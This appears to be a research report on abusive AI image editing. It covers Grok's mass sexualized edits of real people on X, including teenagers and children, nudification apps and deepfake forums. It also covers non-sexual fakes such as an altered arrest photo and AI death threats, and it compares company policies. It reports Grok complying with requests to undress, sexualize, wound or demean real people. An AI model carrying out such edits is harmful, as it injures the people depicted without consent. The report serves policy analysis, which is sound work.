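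Public judgement also matters for legitimacy, because a few unelected companies decide what millions of people can do with their own photos. These companies can defend a rule more easily if most people who take photos and most people who appear in them would endorse it. A rule against undressing people in photos easily meets that standard. In one scenario in the British survey, someone made an intimate deepfake of their partner, told the partner about it and then shared it after an argument. Thirteen per cent of respondents said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and 9% were neutral. That minority is a concern for the police, but it gives companies little reason to carry out such requests.

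Legitimacy can't settle everything, because an edit may hurt only a small minority. About 80% of the respondents in the three-country experiment were white, and the researchers warn that they mostly measured the views of the majority. If a similar sample judged the removal of a woman's headscarf, nearly all the respondents would be people who have never worn one. Researchers who want to know how serious that edit is should ask women who cover their hair and report their answers separately.

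## Requests and images observed on public tools and forums

In nine days around New Year 2026, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, and at least 41% of them probably showed women in a sexualized way. Because Grok's replies on X are public, researchers could study real requests instead of asking people about hypothetical ones. In the most careful sample, most sexualizing requests did not ask for clothing to be removed. People also post requests on online forums, where most concern people who aren't famous.

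### Grok in December and January

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before that post and over 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it. On 8 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and a week later it said Grok's account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing.

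Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, at the New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, used a Google Gemini model to describe each picture and confirmed the results by hand on 100 of them.

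| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Women, in images that the second model judged sexual | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December–1 January | Anyone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |

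The gap between the Times' 41% and CCDH's 65% comes mostly from whose images they counted. The Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. Almost two million of CCDH's estimated three million sexualized images showed women, which is about 43% of all the images Grok posted and close to the Times' figure. Sampling error explains little of the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of only about 0.7 points. Another researcher, Genevieve Oh, put the sexualized share at 85%, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*.

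None of these estimates is based on comparing the pictures with the original photos. If someone asked Grok to brighten a holiday photo of a friend in a swimsuit, CCDH would count the result, and it would count Musk's picture of himself too. CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, so it couldn't separate edits from entirely invented pictures or tell whether anyone had consented. The estimates are strong evidence that Grok made a huge number of sexualized images, but weaker evidence of how many people were wronged.

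Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were under somebody else's post. This figure covers every kind of request, including questions of fact, and only about a quarter of the mentions asked for images. The individual threads are more informative. In several, teenagers posted photos of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked Grok for sexual or degrading versions of the same photos, and Grok produced them.

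### A sample from after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues collected their data between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after both of X's restrictions. They used ten accounts to load Grok's replies page at random times of day and save the most recent conversations, about 20 per visit. They saved 2,039,067 conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. The images were still available for 50,041 of those 51,477 conversations.

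An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 as explicit requests for fake intimate images that Grok had carried out, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them. The confirmed requests make up 3.05% of the 50,041, or 2.94% without the 57 first-person requests.

Fontana and colleagues think the model missed few cases, but their check of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations can't establish this. The model left about 47,000 conversations unflagged, so if it missed one in every hundred of those, there would be about 470 more cases and the rate would be about 4%. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures could also push the rate up, since users or X may have deleted the worst ones. On the other hand, a single annotator made the final decisions about what counted as intimate.

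The drop from about half of all images to 3% doesn't measure how well the restrictions worked, because the January estimates count any picture of someone in scant clothing, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request to sexualize a real person. AI Forensics offers a better comparison because it measured minimal attire both times. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The restrictions therefore seem to have cut the problem sharply without ending it, and Fontana and colleagues found new cases throughout the five weeks they studied.

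A small group of users made many of the requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, about 4% of everyone in the sample who asked Grok for an image. The 170 people with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total, and nine people accounted for a fifth of all cases.

Repeat use matters for refusal policies because a company can see an account's history when a new request arrives. If X had blocked each account after its first confirmed case, it would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%), assuming that nobody opened a new account. Repeat users may account for a larger share of requests than the sample shows, because someone who appears in it once may have made many requests outside it. Even perfect blocking would not protect any user's first victim.

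### What a rule against nudity would miss

Fontana and colleagues used AI models to sort the 1,526 conversations by type of edit, and one conversation could belong to several types. The last column below gives a rough judgement, based on their definitions, of whether each type of request would involve nudity.

| Type of edit | Share of conversations | Nudity? |
|---|---|---|
| Make clothing more revealing or show more skin | 60.4% | Sometimes |
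| Change to a sexualized outfit | 54.1% | Usually not |
| Remove clothing or otherwise expose more of the body | 42.2% | Often |
| Swap in a particular costume | 28.4% | Usually not |
| Add props, other people or effects such as wetness | 25.5% | No |
| Change the pose or viewing angle | 20.2% | No |
| Change the material or make it transparent | 14.7% | Sometimes |
| Enlarge or reshape parts of the body | 10.3% | No |
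| Alter the garment, for example by shortening it | 9.9% | Usually not |
| Replace clothing with swimwear | 5.2% | No |
| Change the face or expression | 5.1% | No |

A tool that refused only requests to remove clothing or expose more of the body would have stopped at most 42.2% of these cases. Refusing only requests for nudity would have stopped fewer, since the 42.2% includes asking Grok to open someone's denim shirt. Also refusing every change of material would have raised the maximum to 57%, assuming no conversation involved both types of request.

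The remaining cases aren't necessarily mild. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good in a picture, after an American immigration agent had killed her in Minneapolis. The picture wasn't nude, and nobody can ask her how much it harmed her. But few people would think a rule had worked if it allowed that edit and refused a fake nude.

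A rule against particular garments doesn't work much better. Swimwear appears in only 5.2% of the later conversations, although "bikini" was among the most prominent words in the December requests that Bouchaud examined. The January ban on bikini edits probably explains some of that difference. Conger and colleagues observed that after the ban, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which may make little difference to the women pictured.

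Refusing every type of edit in the table would go too far, because virtual try-on tools also swap outfits and shortening a hem can be ordinary tailoring. A company would need to know how often such edits occur in the harmless conversations, but Fontana and colleagues didn't report this. If 10% of the other 48,515 conversations involved a change of outfit, refusing all outfit changes would block about 4,850 harmless requests in order to stop the roughly 830 requests for a sexualized outfit. That is nearly six wrongful refusals for each abusive edit stopped.

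### How small changes add up

Three-quarters of the conversations involved at least two types of edit, and they averaged nearly three. Exposing more skin, altering a garment, replacing the outfit and removing clothes tended to occur together. Fontana and colleagues call this incremental editing.

The Grok data show more clearly that users combined several changes than that they made them one step at a time. Each record contains a user's request to Grok, the post it replied to and Grok's answer, so several changes in one record may have come from a single message. Some users did proceed in steps, though it is unclear how many. One, unhappy with an earlier result, asked Grok to move the person into a sexual position.

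A tool that assesses each change separately will approve some pictures that it would refuse if the user requested all the changes at once. If a user starts with a colleague's office portrait and asks for an open collar, then a shorter skirt, then wet fabric, no single request goes much further than the last. A better test compares the newest picture with the first photo in the conversation, much as English and EU law compare an edit with the original. A company would still have to decide how much total change to allow, but it would be measuring the change that the person in the photo would notice.

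### Who the pictures showed

Of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 85.9% concerned one person. Content creators made up 25.1% of the people shown, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7%, adult performers 6.2% and politicians 5.3%, with the rest unclassified. These shares are rough, because the AI model that assigned the roles was often wrong.

Bouchaud's figures look very different, with recognisable public figures in only 6% of images. This is partly because Bouchaud counted all of Grok's images, not only sexualized edits, and partly because Gemini had to recognise the person, which it won't do for most people with a modest online following. A researcher may class someone with 20,000 followers as a public figure even though her colleagues all see her as a private individual. A rule that gave public figures less protection would have to classify people like her,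 and these studies suggest that it would often do so wrongly.

Some of the 1,526 cases look more like mockery of the powerful than abuse. Donald Trump appeared in 20 conversations, more than anyone except a singer and an actress with 28 each, and Musk was also among the most frequent targets. One request put Trump in a gothic bunny costume with thigh-high boots. Fontana and colleagues counted it alongside edits of private women, consistent with their definition. Someone who wants to protect satire would treat the two differently, so the 3% rate doesn't quite match the share of edits a company should refuse.

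### Nudification tools and forums

People refused by a general-purpose tool can go to a nudification website. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 of these sites, some of which also depict people in sexual positions. The average price was $0.64 per image, according to the researchers' summary for USENIX, which published the study. People who took commissions on MrDeepFakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes, charged an average of $87.50 per video. Image and video prices aren't directly comparable, but commissioning a video also required finding a willing expert. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that more and more nudification tools can make a short explicit video from a single photo.

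The market mainly targets women. Tech Policy Press' *New study examines features and policies for 29 AI undressing apps* reports that all 29 apps could produce sexual images of women, but only 12 could produce them of men. The others put women's bodies on the men in uploaded photos. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Of the roughly 2,000 models they studied closely, 96% depicted women.

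The Grok episode suggests that a refusal by ChatGPT or Grok can make a difference even if a fake nude costs 64 cents elsewhere. Nudification sites were already cheap in December 2025, yet Grok's output rose fourteenfold within days once people saw how easy and public the edits were. Many of those users presumably hadn't been customers of nudification sites and wouldn't have become customers if Grok had refused.

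Forums attract more determined users. The Times, citing figures from Han and colleagues, reports that MrDeepFakes hosted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The site accepted only celebrities as targets. 4chan, an anonymous message board, has no such rule. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied its Adult Requests board for 41 days from late January 2026 and identified 16,876 requests for fake intimate images. Of these, 74.75% targeted people who weren't celebrities, and other users answered at least 22.6%.

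Cui and colleagues conclude that abuse has shifted from celebrities towards people in users' own social circles. They compare 4chan, where 55.8% of fakes showed non-celebrities, with earlier work, where the figure was 4.7%. The comparison is weak because the earlier work relied on sites such as MrDeepFakes that excluded or discouraged non-celebrity targets, so demand for fakes of non-celebrities may not be new. Non-celebrities may also be strangers to the requester, who may have found the photo on Instagram.

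In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide better evidence of a personal connection. They read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the same board and classed 86.1% as requests for fakes. Users often described the people in the photos as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Anonymous posters may invent such details, but the pattern fits the surveys, in which victims mostly knew the person responsible.

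A company's refusal policy has little effect on most of this material. Cui and colleagues traced 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and 66.5% of the videos to a model called Wan, all of which anyone can download and run without a filter. Cui and colleagues found few cases in which someone had used a general-purpose service, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites other reports of people using ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis.

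### What happened after the American law

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked whether these events reduced the number of fakes on 4chan and two forums they don't name. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they compared each forum's section on fakes with a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections, choosing the weights so that the mix tracked the fakes section before the events. They attributed any later gap between the two to the events.

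All three forums became busier. On one, the section for fakes gained an average of 737 more posts a week than its comparison group, and on 4chan the gap was 3,294. On the third, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, while two related categories showed no significant change. To check whether the gaps could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for sections unrelated to fakes. The 4chan gap was the most extreme of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten. The evidence against chance was stronger for the first forum and for the AI-generated posts.

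The study shows that the law didn't suppress activity on these forums, but not that the law increased it. Some MrDeepFakes users must have moved to them. Image models also improved during 2025, which would have increased the number of fakes but not other pornography, so the comparison between the two can't remove that effect. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before the House voted. The law had also barely taken effect, since the first conviction and the platforms' removal duty both came only in 2026.

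People who post on these forums seem to have little fear of the law. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025 in *It Takes a Forum*. Many users knew about the regulations but weren't worried about being affected. Medeiros and colleagues think rules at the companies that host tools can do more, and give the example of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which adopted a policy on the likenesses of real people.

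### Getting an image removed

Image tools could be more permissive if platforms quickly removed fakes when victims complained, but in a test on X, removal depended on the type of complaint. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei Li and colleagues uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images and reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of those reported as non-consensual nudity in over three weeks.

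The experiment is small, but the difference is far too large to be chance. With no removals in 25 attempts, the true removal rate is plausibly at most about 12%. X could evidently take images down within a day when copyright law gave it a reason to, but victims often can't use that route because the copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it.

Since then, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule has come into force. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters checked the reporting forms on 16 platforms around that date. Providing a form is easier than removing images promptly, and only repeating the experiment would show whether X now acts on both kinds of report. The Grok episode gives little reason for confidence. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29%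 of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, after two weeks of international outrage.

### Whether distribution is a useful criterion

A policy based on distribution would be strict where a tool publishes its results and more lenient where it gives the user a private file. xAI's January restrictions roughly followed this pattern, covering Grok's account on X but not its separate app and website. The most explicit images were possible outside X, where publication was least certain. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations from outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians.

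Images made with the private tool can also become public, so this arrangement may not satisfy people who believe that sharing causes most of the harm. AI Forensics points out that chatbots offer "share" links, which can make a conversation accessible to people who were never meant to see it. It argues that the law shouldn't require public sharing before an abusive image counts as an offence. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Grok's site was still hosting fakes of well-known women months after the pledge.

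People who make fakes disagree about whether to share them publicly. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, found that public humiliation was a common motive in requests for fakes, with people posting the results openly to do as much damage as possible. Others prefer to keep them private. Indicator quotes one maker who complained that people using Grok under girls' posts would ruin it for everyone, and said it "should be done in private groups". A rule against public sharing alone would not stop people from sharing fakes in those groups.

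The size of the audience is also a poor guide to harm. Cui and colleagues found fakes of the same celebrity in 38 different threads, while fakes of people who weren't famous rarely left the thread where they were requested. But some of the people who fulfil requests on 4chan ask for the target's name and her relationship to the requester, and any reader can use the name to find her, her employer or her family. Jesse, who sent fakes to a woman's colleagues and daughter, reached far fewer people than a popular thread does but probably hurt her more. Cui and colleagues could also see only one public board, so they couldn't have known if a requester saved a picture and sent it to the woman's friends.

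### What the records leave out

Public records rarely show whether the person pictured consented, but occasionally they show that the person did not. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied to a sexualized picture of herself on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission". X could have used a reply like that to refuse further edits of her photos, but she could object this way only after the first picture was posted and she had seen it.

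Grok's X account and 4chan are both public, so data from them can't be used to estimate what share of privately made fakes eventually become public. The companies that run private tools could measure how often users ask for such edits, but not what happens to the files afterwards.

The records also don't show what happened to the people in the pictures. CCDH's three million images might have caused three million injuries or far fewer, depending on who saw them and how the people pictured felt. Researchers could in principle contact a random sample of the people Grok sexualized and compare those shown in bikinis with those shown nude. The victim surveys lack that comparison, but some people would first learn of the pictures from the researchers.

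## Reported cases of harmful edits that were not sexual

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a photo of an arrested protester that someone had altered to show her sobbing. She found it degrading. Journalists have documented other non-sexual fakes that frightened, misrepresented or upset people, so an edit can be abusive without being sexual. Deciding which edits to refuse is much harder, because most of these cases closely resemble harmless edits.

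### An arrested protester made to cry

Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, helped organise a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a pastor is also an official of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. After agents arrested her, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photo on X in which she looked calm. The White House posted an altered version 33 minutes later, according to *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal. The badge on the person behind her and the light through the curtain are identical in both images, so both show the same moment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says the alteration darkened her skin.

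The evidence that the picture is false is unusually strong. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that her husband filmed more than seven minutes of the arrest and that she never appears to cry in the footage. It is much less clear which tool made the edit. For *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), The Intercept checked the picture with SynthID, Google's system for detecting hidden marks that its AI tools leave in images. The first test indicated that someone had used Google's AI, but a later one classed the picture as authentic. It is therefore unknown whether a company's refusal policy could have stopped the edit. None of these reports mentions X removing the post.

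Levy Armstrong compared the picture to racist depictions from the Jim Crow era, according to The Independent's *Protester speaks out after White House’s AI-altered image of her arrest*. It also reminded her of how people once disfigured the bodies of the enslaved to frighten others out of rebelling (IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*).

Any damage to her legal case is speculative, and two defence lawyers asked by The Intercept disagreed about it. Jeffrey Lichtman thought the picture could prejudice people against her, since some may read fear as guilt. Ron Kuby thought no judge would do much about the picture and that the real outrage was the prosecution. Her own lawyers have since cited the picture in court as evidence of the government's bad faith.

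White House officials defended the post as a joke. "The memes will continue," wrote Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director. The administration had shared plenty of cartoonish AI pictures before, but David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, found the purpose of this one "much more ambiguous" (Huamani 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*). Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's posts, said that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents might be confused because it looks real. Henry thus conceded the main objection, that some viewers will take the picture for a news photo. A drawing of Levy Armstrong in tears would have been an ordinary political insult. A visible label might also have helped, since Kugler and Pace found that labels make non-sexual fakes seem less wrong.

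### Real people shown injured or dead

Caitlin Roper works for Collective Shout, an Australian group that was campaigning in 2025 against video games glorifying rape and sexual torture. Harassers sent her hundreds of posts, including AI images and videos that showed her dead. In some of the videos she wore a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photo. The abuse left her traumatised, and she said such details made it feel like "a different kind of violation", according to The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a New York Times reprint.

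X took down some of the images and accounts, but repeatedly told Roper that other posts depicting her violent death did not break its rules. When she posted some examples to show people what she was receiving, X told her she had broken its rules on gratuitous gore and temporarily locked her account. X therefore erred both in leaving up some pictures that threatened her and in penalizing her for sharing similar ones as evidence.

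Some of the harassers claimed to have made the images with Grok. Their claim is unconfirmed, but Times reporters found that Grok readily added a bloody gunshot wound to a photo of a real person. Futurism's *No Consent* reports that Grok's users on X also asked it to give women black eyes and bruises, make them look scared and write humiliating phrases on their bodies. Adding bruises to a classmate is therefore a realistic test case. An essay published by the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, mentions Grok pictures of Renée Good with bullet holes, made in the days after an immigration agent shot her dead. Such pictures could still horrify her family.

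These pictures work as threats even though they deceive no one, and a threat can be effective without looking like a photo. In 2023 a Florida judge received a video in which a figure who looked and walked like her was hacked and shot to death. The sender had most likely made it with the character editor in the video game *Grand Theft Auto 5*. The dress in Roper's case suggests that realistic detail makes a threat worse, but a tool that allowed any cartoon-style violence would have allowed something like the judge's video.

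The violence is also sometimes connected to sex. Many of the Grok images that Futurism describes put women in restraints, and Roper's harassers were reacting to a campaign about sexual violence. But a rule against sexual content still wouldn't cover edits that add only a wound, whatever the motive.

### Fakes at school

Thomas Michael, who works on pupil welfare at a school in the West Midlands, discovered a fake video of himself in 2026. It showed him at a wedding, throwing a bunch of flowers that no woman caught, and the caption suggested that he was talking to sixth-form girls instead. Pupils sent ideas to an anonymous TikTok account, which closed whenever teachers found it and reopened under a new name. Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* quotes him saying that some colleagues could brush such videos off and others were upset. Not knowing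 who had made them bothered him most and left him wary of whoever he was talking to.

A tool asked to make this video would have had only a man throwing a bouquet to assess, because the accusation was in the caption, which someone could add in TikTok afterwards. *Terrifying new frontier as teachers face AI abuse*, from the teachers' union NASUWT, describes cruder versions in which pupils and parents secretly record teachers and use AI to make them appear to shout and swear, so the false accusation is in the fake itself. The union has an interest in stressing the threat to its members, but the technique is simple enough that there is little reason to doubt it happens.

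*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the best figures on pupils, from a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. The Center asked 1,030 American students in the last four years of school whether they had heard of a deepfake of someone connected with their school in 2024–25. Thirty-six per cent had, and 12% had heard of a sexual one. If everyone in the second group also answered yes to the broader question, 24% had heard only of non-sexual deepfakes, twice as many as had heard of a sexual one.

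That doesn't show that non-sexual fakes are twice as common or twice as harmful, because a whole school can hear about one video, and the definition covered any realistic fake of someone doing something they hadn't done, including a joke that its subject enjoyed. The answers may also be unreliable. Among students who said their school used AI in many ways, 61% had heard of a deepfake, compared with 16% of those who reported few uses or none. The researchers treat this as a sign that risks rise with AI use, but it may also be that some students tick "yes" more readily than others, which would produce the same pattern.

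Non-sexual fakes can also cause trouble for people they don't show. A deepfake of a student carrying a gun sent an American high school into lockdown in spring 2025, according to The Star. An image tool might treat a gun in a teenager's hand as a prop, but a realistic video of a student with a gun amounts to a false report of an emergency.

### Dead celebrities in Sora videos

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, in September 2025. Living users could record themselves and decide who could put them in videos. Dead people had no such control, and users soon made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. These were new videos rather than edits of an uploaded photo, but they raise the same question of who may decide how a person appears.

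About three weeks after the launch of Sora 2, OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. The company said there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately control their likenesses, according to The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions*. But King's daughter Bernice wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that it wasn't clear who would count as a historical figure, or whether each family would have to write in separately.

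OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after family estates and an actors' union had protested, AP (2026) noted when the company announced that it was closing the app. People without an estate or union to represent them would presumably have had more trouble getting the company's attention.

People kept sending Robin Williams's daughter Zelda AI videos of her late father, and she begged them to stop "doing this to him and to me" (TheWrap's *Robin Williams’ Daughter Begs Fans to Stop Sending Her AI Videos*). Gizmodo's *Please Stop Sending Robin Williams’s Daughter AI Videos of Her Dad* describes the senders as probably well-meaning. If so, affectionate clips still distressed her, and a tool could not have predicted this from the images or the users' motives, because the harm came from sending the clips to her.

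The boxer and influencer Jake Paul, by contrast, allowed people to use his likeness. Sora users made videos of police confronting him over a fake hit-and-run and of him causing a scene on an aeroplane, and he reportedly joined in by posting a video of himself having a meltdown in Starbucks. The King and Paul videos both showed men in trouble with the police, and the clearest difference is that Paul had given permission. King's videos also drew on racist stereotypes, though, which would be objectionable even with permission.

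### Headscarves, race and weight

The evidence on religious dress is thinner. Tenbarge had already reported that Grok users were removing women's hijabs, and the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) condemned the alleged use of Grok to "unveil" Muslim women and make explicit images of them. It demanded that Elon Musk stop this, even if that meant suspending Grok. CAIR's statement shows that an organisation representing many of those affected considers unveiling an abuse, but it doesn't describe any individual woman's experience or separate the distress of being unveiled from that of being undressed. X's January restrictions concerned revealing clothing and don't obviously cover the removal of a hijab.

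The darkening of Levy Armstrong's skin is the clearest case involving race, but the edited photo also added tears, so we can't tell from her reaction how much each change mattered. None of these reports concerns an edit that only made someone look heavier, though such edits could easily be common in playground bullying without reaching a newspaper.

### Harmless edits that look the same

Each harmful edit has an ordinary counterpart.

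| Edit | A harmful use | A harmless or valuable use | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change someone's expression | Make an arrested woman sob | Fix a scowl in a family group photo | Whether people will take it as a record of an event |
| Add wounds | Threaten a campaigner | Plan film make-up or train first-aiders | What the user does with the picture |
| Bring a dead person back | Send clips to a daughter who doesn't want them | Restore or animate a photo of one's own grandfather | Who wants to see it |
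| Remove a headscarf | Unveil a Muslim woman in public | Let her preview a haircut in private | Who is asking, and who sees it |
| Change someone's weight | Mock a classmate | Show a patient the likely result of treatment | Who is asking |
| Stage an embarrassing scene | Suggest that a teacher pursues pupils | Make a birthday video for a friend, or satire | The accusation, and sometimes permission |

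The entries in the last column are mostly facts about people, but the tool gets only a photo and a one-sentence instruction. Costume edits have a similar problem, since a user could give nearly the same instruction to put a friend in a nun's habit for a party invitation as to put a Muslim woman in one to mock her faith.

Journalism is a special case because reporters need to use the harmful picture itself. The Guardian made a slider that let readers move between the real and altered photos of Levy Armstrong, and EFF praised it for showing clearly what had changed. A reporter could reasonably ask an image tool to put the two versions side by side or circle the differences. A tool that refused to touch the altered picture would repeat the mistake X made when it treated Roper's evidence as an offence. But people could easily fool a tool that made the original alteration for anyone who claimed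 to be a journalist.

### What case reports can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that non-sexual edits can hurt people, and this section describes several. But these cases can't show how often such edits do harm, because nobody counts the harmless ones and newspapers have no reason to report them.

Reporters also hear about some victims far more than others. Levy Armstrong had a lawyer, a spokesperson and a husband who filmed the arrest, and it was the White House that sent out the image. Roper was an experienced campaigner, and the King family had an estate. Michael is the closest to an ordinary person, and he spoke to a specialist education paper. A 13-year-old whose classmates passed round a fake picture of him with a black eye would probably appear, if at all, only as one of Laird and colleagues' 36%. Sexual fakes are also counted more carefully. Schools Week published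 a poll of teachers in England in which 23% of secondary teachers knew of a pupil making a sexual image of another pupil, but the article's evidence on non-sexual fakes of staff is anecdotal.

The number of articles about a case is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, since several accounts of Levy Armstrong's arrest come from the same news agency. Databases of AI incidents can also add errors. The OECD's *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Image, Sparking Misinformation Controversy* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with an AI-written summary, lists reputational harm as a result. That is plausible, but the sources closer to the event contain no evidence that anyone thought worse of her, only her lawyer's accusation of defamation and some speculation about jurors.

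The cases also don't establish whether sexual fakes usually hurt people more than non-sexual ones. Roper's fear and Levy Armstrong's humiliation were serious, but nobody has measured them on the same scale as the distress of someone shown in a fake nude. The cases therefore answer only part of Räsänen's challenge, by showing that non-sexual fakes can also wrong people badly.

### Whether any criterion separates the cases

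Realism is a good test for fakes that deceive. The altered arrest photo and the fake of the student with the gun did damage because people could believe them, while the politician in the clown costume is harmless largely because nobody would take it as news. Denmark's proposed right against realistic imitations follows the same logic. But the test fails for threats, as the Florida judge's video shows, and it would rule out the birthday video along with the fake of the teacher.

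Distribution is a better place to draw the line for these edits than for sexual ones, because in every case here the harm came from someone seeing the picture, whether that was the public, a school or only the person shown. It is hard to say what would have been wrong with the crying photo if a White House aide had made it and deleted it. But the harm doesn't require a large audience. Roper would have been frightened by pictures sent to her alone, and Zelda Williams objected to receiving clips that other people might enjoy.

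Hostile targeting describes what happened to Levy Armstrong and Roper, and probably to Michael. It doesn't cover Williams's case, and it would cover most satire, because satirists usually mean to hurt their targets. Consent distinguishes Paul's case from King's, and the haircut from the unveiling. Its weakness is that politicians don't consent to caricature and shouldn't have to.

A narrower rule with two parts fits the cases better. Most of the harmful pictures either falsely but believably show something a person did or went through, or show a real person being hurt to frighten that person. The clown costume edit does neither. The rule still misses the unveiled woman and the clips sent to Williams, and applying it requires guessing what viewers will believe and what the user intends. The wound is the easiest part to detect, because the user has to ask for it.

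## The published rules of image tools and how reliably they can be applied

OpenAI, Google and xAI all forbid users to make fake intimate images of people who haven't consented. None cites a study of victims to support its rules, and the rules differ on swimwear, public figures and children. Some rules depend on facts that only the user knows, so a tool can't apply them when it receives a request.

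### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "non-consensual intimate content", threats and harassment. They don't define "intimate", so it is unclear whether they ban editing a stranger into a bikini. They also ban using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A believable photo of a politician in a clown costume might break that rule, but an obvious cartoon would not. Another clause forbids using the company's services to shame minors over their body type or appearance. Making a 15-year-old classmate look heavier in a photo to mock her clearly breaks that clause, though few laws on fakes would cover the edit.

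Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates "non-consensual intimate imagery", and anything sexually explicit made for pornography or sexual gratification. It also bans bullying and "the insulting of others", which surely includes the clown costume. Satire therefore depends on Google's exceptions for artistic and educational work and for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which cover its chatbot's output, rule out "excessive blood, gore, or injuries". A few bruises on a classmate's face might not count as excessive, though the guidelines separately rule out bullying.

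SpaceXSI (2026), the name xAI now uses in its policies, has the most specific rule on sexual edits. The company forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context. The company also forbids portraying someone in a false light, which would cover a picture like the one of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears.

The table covers the main differences. Some entries come from the companies' product launch statements or help pages.

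| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Bans non-consensual intimate content | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery and pornography | Bans undressing real people |
| Swimwear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not in the policy, but X announced a block on edits involving bikinis |
| Public figures | Allowed from March 2025, with an opt-out | No separate rule for users, but a filter for developers can detect photorealistic celebrities | No separate rule |
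| Minors | No sexualization or body-shaming, and at first no edits of children's photos | No sexualization, and users under 18 can't edit images | No sexualization |
| Consent | Required if a likeness could pass as authentic | Using someone's image without consent can count as misuse | No stated exception for people who consent |

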